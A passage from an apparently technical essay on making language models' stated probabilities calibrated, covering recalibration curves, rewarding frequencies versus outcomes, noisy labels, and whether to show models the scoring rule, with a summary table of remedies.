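Developers should also measure the curve on the kind of output they want to correct. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat could calculate the right probabilities for familiar random events, but the token probabilities they assigned to the possible answers did not match those values. A curve for stated numbers would not correct those token probabilities.

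### Ordinary recalibration

Developers more often fit a curve to outcomes. They collect a trained model's answers, find, for example, that those given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and replace 90% with 70%. This corrects for mistaken beliefs and misreporting together, whereas a curve fitted to known probabilities is meant to correct only for misreporting.

Neither method can recover distinctions missing from the reports. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial questions, normalized training led to reports of 99% for every event with a chance above one half. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, recalibration would turn 99% into 75% and 1% into 25%. The new reports would be perfectly calibrated, but a user still couldn't tell a 55% chance from a 95% one, because both would be reported as 75%. Recalibration would lower the average Brier penalty from 0.245 to 0.188,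 while honest reports would lower it to 0.167.

A developer who trains the model further would also have to measure the curve again. Even without further training, a curve for short factual questions may not suit medical ones, just as the curve for simple dice events in Ouagadougou would have corrected reports about sums of dice too little. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites earlier evidence that calibration gets worse when the questions change. It also notes that correcting reports afterwards does not remove any bad incentive in training.

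How well the correction works also depends on the data used to fit it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) deliberately corrupted the probabilities used to fit a correction for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4. Underconfident probabilities raised the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.174, and heavy random noise raised it to 0.138. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 84%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Fitting the correction to yes-or-no outcomes alone gave a calibration error of 0.030.

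Ma and colleagues conclude that correction after training is not enough, because a small classifier trained on the model's word probabilities had a calibration error of 0.271. This is a weak test because the classifier had limited information for predicting which answers were right, and Ma and colleagues report no result for a simple curve fitted to stated confidences. Classifiers trained by Damani and colleagues and by Bani-Harouni and colleagues did much better.

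Training on known probabilities might remove the distortion at its source, but there is little evidence yet. *inkling-calibration*, a small hobby project, trained a language model called Inkling to estimate the chance of winning poker hands that a program had already solved. The model overstated the chances of weak hands by 12 to 15 points, and training with the Brier score did not fix this. The runs lasted only three to five updates, so they are weak evidence of what longer training would do.

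### Rewarding a frequency instead of one outcome

The reward can also compare the model's report with a known or well-estimated probability instead of the outcome. An event with a 75% chance has an outcome of 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The share of 100 similar events that happened has a standard deviation of only 4.3 points, so a reward for reporting a probability close to that share is much less noisy.

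Singh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to forecast American football games, using how often teams had won from similar situations in the past. Rewarding the model according to who won had failed, they say, because a single result is a noisy guide to the chance of winning and because training the final number made the reasoning written before it incoherent. They therefore also kept the reward from changing the reasoning. One version had the model give its forecast without writing any reasoning first, and another used a mask like that of Ma and colleagues.

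The version that answered directly matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. But the frontier model and a simple table of past results had the same Brier score as this version. The experiment shows that the reward can teach calibration, but it provides no evidence that the trained model forecasts better than the table.

Rewarding a model for matching past frequencies can penalize it for using relevant new information. Suppose a team's quarterback has just been injured, and the past frequency ignores injuries. A model that correctly lowers its estimate of the team's chance of winning moves away from that frequency and loses reward. If the reward depended on who won, the same change would increase its reward on average. Past frequencies are suitable targets for situations that recur often, but many important events have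 few close precedents.

Single outcomes can also work. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-32B's forecasts using only the eventual outcomes, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* reported better calibration with the same kind of reward. One possible reason for the difference is that all the plays in a football game share one final result. Thousands of plays may come from only a few dozen games, and a surprising result misleads the model about every play in its game.

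Developers can also choose less noisy questions. *OpenForecaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that models that reason poorly often answer yes-or-no questions correctly by luck, and favours open-ended questions for training.

None of this removes errors in the recorded outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that such errors can reward keeping forecasts away from 0% and 100% over reporting the truth. If 2% of results are recorded the wrong way round, events with a 99% chance are recorded as happening about 97% of the time. Averaging more results makes the estimate of 97% more precise, and a model trained on it will learn that figure instead of 99%.

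### Whether to tell the model how it is scored

In Danz and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment, people reported more truthfully when they saw no details of the payments. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs all discourage truthful reports.

Leaving the reward formula out of the prompt does not change the incentive in a plain policy gradient, because the algorithm calculates each update from the rewards whether or not the prompt mentions them. Some participants in Pittsburgh misjudged how to combine two chances of winning. The algorithm cannot make this error, because outcomes affect the average update in proportion to how often they occur.

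The finding in humans could still apply to a model that reasons about its score before answering. Withholding the formula may not prevent false reports for long, because feedback alone increased them in the Pittsburgh experiment, and a model in training receives far more feedback than the participants did.

Tests on released models give mixed evidence about the effect of written incentives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a right one and earn 0 for declining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The stated confidences hardly changed with the penalty, as honesty requires, since a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models also kept answering when the penalty was high. GPT-5-nano stated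 an average confidence of 51% on a very hard test and still answered most questions. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to its stated confidences, its average score, divided by the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

Vaguer wording had more effect on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that praising caution reduced the model's confident errors, while praising competence increased them. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an imaginary currency on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time and those with small bets much less often, so bet size was a useful sign of confidence. But it was not a probability, because at fixed odds a bettor who only maximised expected winnings would bet the limit on every favourable question.

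OpenAI, by contrast, recommends that if a test rewards answers only above some confidence threshold, its instructions should state the threshold, because no single policy is best for every threshold. This is compatible with withholding the scoring formula. A model needs the threshold to decide whether to answer, but a model asked only for a probability doesn't need the formula, because reporting its honest probability is the best policy under every strictly proper rule.

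A developer could test for the effect by asking a model about events with known probabilities and including the scoring formula in half the prompts. If the model's reports moved towards 50% when the formula was present, the model would show the same pattern as people. Yamin and colleagues compared prompts in a similar way, but did not know the patients' true risks.

### Remedies and evidence

| Fault | Laboratory remedy | Counterpart in training | Evidence from models |
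|---|---|---|---|
| Training applies a curve to rewards | Pay in chances of winning | Binarized reward | Derived only; a plain policy gradient doesn't need it |
| The same, with a known curve | Payments fitted to one person | Reward transformed to cancel the curve | Derived from Liu and Saona' rule |
| Normalization when outputs share an outcome | None; binarizing with separate draws gives 0.97 for a true 0.8 in large groups | Remove normalization, or binarize with one draw per group | Several experiments support removal; the shared draw is only derived |
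| The confidence reward affects the answer | Pay for one task at random | Separate signals for answer and confidence | Ma and colleagues kept accuracy and improved calibration |
| Reports err in a consistent way | Correction curve from known probabilities | The same curve, or recalibration on outcomes | Dai and colleagues measured errors against exact probabilities; the curve itself is untested, and recalibration can fail on new questions |
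| Single outcomes are noisy | Use events with known probabilities | Reward closeness to a past frequency | Singh and colleagues matched the betting market's calibration in one sport |
| Seeing the payments distorts reports | Withhold the formula | Leave the formula out of the prompt | Mixed results from prompts; no effect on the incentive in a plain policy gradient |
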